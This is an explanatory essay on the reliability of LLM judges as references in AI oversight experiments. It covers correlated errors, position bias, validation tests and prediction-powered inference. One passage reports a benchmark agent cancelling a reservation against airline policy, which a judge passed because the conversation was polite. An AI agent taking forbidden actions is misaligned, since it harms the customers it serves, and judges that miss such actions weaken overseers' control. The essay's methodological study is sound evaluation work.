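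Now suppose the overseers use an assistant that makes many of the same mistakes as the reference model. With its help, they correctly answer 85 percent of the questions the reference gets right, but only 20 percent of those it gets wrong. Their true accuracy is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.20, or 75 percent. Their measured accuracy is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.80, or 84 percent, because the mistakes they share with the reference are scored as correct. If their true accuracy without the assistant was 60 percent, with errors independent of the reference's, it would have been measured as 57 percent. The true gain is therefore 15 points, and the measured gain is 27. Applying the correction for independent errors would increase the overestimate, raising the accuracy figure from 84 to 99 percent.

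For yes-or-no questions, the distortion depends on only two quantities. If the reference has accuracy r, and the overseers have accuracy w on the questions it gets wrong, then

measured accuracy − true accuracy = (1 − r)(1 − 2w)

The table applies this formula with r at 85 percent. All figures are percentages.

| Overseers | True accuracy | Accuracy where the reference is wrong | Measured accuracy |
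|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Assisted, independent errors | 80 | 80 | 71 |
| Assisted, shared errors | 75 | 20 | 84 |
| Assisted, no real benefit | 60 | 10 | 72 |
| Same verdicts as the reference | 85 | 0 | 100 |
| Always right | 100 | 100 | 85 |

In the fourth row, the assistant moves the overseers' mistakes onto questions that the reference also gets wrong, so the experiment reports a gain of 15 points even though the overseers are no more accurate.

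In the last two rows, perfect overseers score lower than overseers who copy the reference's mistakes, which is a problem for any method that helps overseers surpass the reference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a general version of this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose several systems correctly answer every yes-or-no question that the reference answers correctly, and differ only in how many of the other questions they get right. Scoring them against the reference then reverses their true order.

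A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will rank systems correctly. If a judge agrees with the truth 85 percent of the time, the score it gives a system can be biased by as much as 15 points in either direction, so it could put two systems in the wrong order even if they differ by almost 30 points. Without further assumptions, a researcher would need a judge with more than 99 percent agreement on both systems to be sure of ranking them correctly when they are 2 points apart. These are worst cases, but an oversight experiment whose assistant shares the judge's errors comes closer to them than most uses of a judge do.

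### Evidence that models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Counting only joint errors keeps two accurate models from seeming similar just because both are usually right. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, and considerably more so when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

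Two good models may choose the same wrong option because it is nearly right, so some of this correlation may not reflect a common misconception. The paper also discusses a measure by Goel and colleagues (2025) that uses agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models assign to each option. It suggests this measure may be preferable when those probabilities are available.

Researchers naturally choose the strongest model available as the reference. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a capable assistant is more likely to share the ones that remain. Overall, a more accurate reference still measures overseers' accuracy better. If overseers are right on only 10 percent of the questions the reference gets wrong, a reference that is right 85 percent of the time would overstate their accuracy by 12 percentage points, and one that is right 95 percent of the time would overstate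 it by 4.

Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question always give the same verdict, so their shared errors depend on whether they err on the same items. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests this by changing prompts in ways that should not affect a verdict, such as reversing the order of two answers. When one 2026 judge changed its verdict on a prompt, a second judge also changed its verdict 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent when the first did not. Close calls would produce some of this overlap even if the judges had nothing else in common.

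*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) gives an example of faults that people catch more often than models do. It uses BLiMP, a test made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. According to a separate group of people, a validator should flag 5.5 percent of the pairs. One person found 47 percent of these, while the model validators found 9 to 20 percent. A panel of three models found 11 percent, so combining models did not help.

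Yet the models agreed with the majority of people on 94 to 95 percent of all pairs, compared with 87 percent for a single person. People raise many false alarms, which lowers their agreement, while a validator that never flagged anything would agree 94.5 percent of the time. On a similar test in French, the models found 38 to 46 percent of the faulty pairs, close to a single person's 50 percent, so the models' weakness at finding faulty pairs depends on the material.

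### Judges that repeat themselves

A judge can repeat the same mistake every time. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) demonstrated this with tau2-bench, which tests AI agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers and can change customer records. The benchmark's native scoring compares the final records with the correct ones. In one case, an agent canceled a reservation in violation of the airline's policy. Native scoring failed the agent, but the judge passed it because the conversation was polite and ended smoothly.

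The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2 percent of 2,160 conversations but agreed with native scoring on only 56.2 percent. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed. Passing every conversation would have given 53.4 percent agreement, and the judge's kappa with native scoring works out to about 0.07.

Im and a colleague also labeled by hand whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 120 conversations. Native scoring, which uses an answer key, matched their labels 82 percent of the time, so even an answer key is an imperfect reference. GPT-4.1-mini matched them 58 percent of the time. Both figures are weighted to represent the full set.

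GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, matched the labels 74 percent of the time, but it passed 6 of the 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. When Im added the policy document to its prompt, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. A reference that is right 74 percent of the time would, by the earlier formula, shrink a 20-point gain to about 10 points even if its errors were independent.

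Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and found the same combination of consistency and bias. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would have perfect test-retest reliability. Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. But when shown each pair of answers in both orders, Qwen chose its favored position about 69 percent of the time and Gemini about 63 percent. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time.

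Norman and colleagues also report that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains less than half of that difference, since 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when there are two equally common verdicts. The rest probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and their kappa appears to include.

A judge validated on one task may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the answers are objectively right or wrong. Researchers who use a model's verdicts as the expert reference therefore need to validate the model on the material that the overseers will see.

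### Judges that agree with one another

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares how well LLM judges agree with each other and how well they agree with people. In one part of the study, five LLM judges and three people rated the same answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of figures below are the correlations the paper reports.

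The last two columns are calculated from them. If n judges are equally good and their scores vary equally, the correlation between their average and a person's ratings is

r_JP / √((1 + (n − 1) r_JJ) / n)

where r_JP is the correlation between one judge and a person, and r_JJ is the correlation between two judges. As n grows, this approaches r_JP / √r_JJ.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | One judge and a person | Unlimited judges and a person | Unlimited people and a person |
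|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

On linguistic acceptability, two model judges agreed as much as two people did, but a judge and a person agreed much less. Averaging judges cancels their individual noise but not what they have in common. Even an unlimited panel of these judges would predict a person's ratings only about as well as one other person does. The difference between judges and people was smallest for task quality, which measures whether an answer meets requirements a rater can verify.

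Zhou and colleagues report agreement of 0.87 to 0.90 among models, which corresponds to the "two judges" column. Their judge may well have agreed with people too, since it checked fairly concrete requirements, but agreement among models doesn't establish this. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research agents, also compares two model judges. DeepSeek and Qwen agreed on 92.8 percent of verdicts (κ = 0.72), although Qwen passed 648 of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek failed. The paper names independent human labels as the next step.

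Comparing judges is still worthwhile, because disagreement between them shows that a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), people had voted on 4,000 comparisons between nine AI systems, and five judges each assessed the same comparisons. The median kappa between judge and voters was 0.217. Of the 36 pairs of systems, two judges each ordered 2 differently from the voters, two others each ordered 6 differently, and the fifth ordered 15 differently. An oversight experiment that compared nine methods could have a different winner depending on which of these judges supplied the reference.

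### Testing whether a judge can replace an expert

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* gives researchers a procedure for deciding whether a judge can take an expert's place, the same one that six models failed on MT-Bench. Its steps are:

1. At least three experts and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one expert aside and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that expert better matches the remaining experts. If they match equally well, both get credit for the item.
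3. The researcher calculates the share of items for which each got credit. A statistical test then determines whether the judge's share falls short of the expert's by less than a margin chosen in advance. The margin allows for the fact that the judge is much cheaper.
4. The researcher repeats this for every expert. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose there are 100 items. The expert matches the others better on 16, the judge does so on 10, and they do equally well on 74. Ties count for both, so the expert gets credit for 90 items and the judge for 84. The judge's shortfall is 6 points, with a standard error of about 5. If the margin is 20 points, the shortfall is 2.8 standard errors below it, so the judge succeeds against this expert. With only 30 items and the same proportions, the standard error would be about 9 points, and the evidence would be too weak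 to conclude that the judge succeeds.

Many researchers do less than the first step. Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 healthcare studies and found that the median number of experts who checked the judge was three. Only five studies used 20 or more.

On nine of the ten datasets in the paper, at least one model passed with some prompt. But the researchers tried six models and four prompting techniques, and with that many attempts a mediocre judge may pass by luck. Someone planning an oversight experiment should choose the judge and prompt before testing them, or confirm the result on new items.

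The procedure also requires the same experts to label every item, which is often impractical when each item takes an hour. *AltRA-Test*, by some of the same researchers, needs at least three human labels per item but lets different people label different items. A program repeatedly draws a random sample of items, with three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again.

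The judge passes if it lowers alpha by no more than a set margin in at least 95 percent of the samples. The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the alpha among people. If that alpha is 0.60, the judge may lower it by 0.04. On MultiPref, the set of preferences where people's alpha was 0.28, the judge may lower it by 0.07.

Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers recommend it only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be no common standard for the judge to match.

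Neither test shows whether a judge shares errors with the overseers' assistant. A judge that is right 85 percent of the time could easily pass if each expert on the task is also right 85 percent of the time, and it could still inflate a true gain of 15 points to a measured 27. To detect this, the researcher needs experts to assess some answers from both assisted and unassisted overseers, and can then check whether the gain is the same by the experts' verdicts as by the judge's.

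### How many expert labels a judge can save

Those expert verdicts can also correct the result, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large number of answers, and experts score a random sample. The corrected score is

judge's average on the large set + average of (expert's score − judge's score) on the sample

In the example with shared errors, the judge's average for the assisted overseers is 84 percent. On the sample, the experts' scores would average about 9 points lower than the judge's, so the corrected figure is 75 percent. The method works even when errors are shared, because it measures the bias directly. Each group of overseers needs its own correction, since the same judge scores the unassisted group 3 points too low.

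The correction saves fewer expert labels than one might hope. Dorner and colleagues prove that adding a judge's yes-or-no verdicts to randomly chosen expert labels can make those labels worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many, where ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's scores. This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the scores, however many verdicts the judge supplies. For the assisted overseers in the example, ρ² is about 0.32, so 200 expert labels are worth at most about 290. With the 200 labels alone, the margin of error is about 6 points. Adding 5,000 model verdicts reduces it to about 5.

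Their main theorem covers judges that are no better than the system they assess. If the judge is right at least 50 percent of the time but no more often than the system is, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels. This makes sense because the experts are measuring how often the system fails. If it fails on 10 percent of questions and the judge is wrong about at least 10 percent of its answers, the judge's mistakes are at least as common as the failures it is supposed to count.

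A judge can agree with experts often and still save no expert labels. Suppose a system succeeds 90 percent of the time and a judge passes 90 percent of its answers at random. The judge agrees with the experts 82 percent of the time and gets the average success rate exactly right. But its verdicts are unrelated to the experts', and the researcher can't know that its average is right without checking it against expert labels.

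Dorner and colleagues measured how much a judge could reduce the labeling needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench. Yes-or-no verdicts from a judge less than doubled the value of the labels in almost every case. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the probabilities that a judge assigns to its answers helped somewhat.

The limit is looser when judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the labels can be worth up to four times their number. A judge with a checklist or reference answer could have this advantage.

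Adding human labels can also reduce error more than adding judges. In AICET's tests on feedback about faulty student programs, a majority vote of 14 judges reduced the largest error in a model's estimated score only from 17.6 to 14.8 percentage points. Because the judges tended to approve feedback, rejecting it when any four of them objected cut the error to 2.8 points. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human labeling reduced it to 1.2 points.

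### The case for a model reference

Some researchers cannot get enough experts at any reasonable price. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*. They work at IBM on modernizing programs in old languages such as COBOL and PL/I. Few people can still review such code well, and human-labeled examples are scarce. The researchers see model judges as a scalable alternative but warn that unvalidated judges can reinforce one another's mistakes. They developed a method for checking judges against the few human labels available.

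A single expert can also be a worse reference than a good model. If errors are independent and one expert is right 75 percent of the time, a true gain of 20 points would be measured as 10. With a model that is right 85 percent of the time, it would be measured as 14, and the experiment would need only about half as many answers to detect it. Having three experts vote would help, but would triple the cost. The model loses its advantage if it shares the assistant's errors, and collecting more of its verdicts won't correct for that.

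Experts' verdicts can also be misleading when researchers reduce them to one correct label per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that many rating criteria have several valid interpretations. An overseer or judge who applies a different valid interpretation will then appear wrong.

Current models do quite well as references for narrow questions. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, uses GPT-6.1 Sol to check specific criteria. People graded 290 of these decisions without seeing the model's verdicts. The model agreed with them on 89.9 percent of the 278 decisions where they had a consensus (κ = 0.75). They confirmed 94 percent of its passes but only 80 percent of its fails, so anyone using it as a reference should have people recheck the fails.

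Disagreement between models can also help researchers decide where to use scarce experts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), specialists with doctorates labeled texts from two published studies. They agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on texts where several models agreed, but only 60 percent of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Sending the disputed texts to a panel of experts would therefore focus their time on the hardest cases. The experts would still need to label a random sample of the undisputed texts, because any mistakes that all the models share would be among them.
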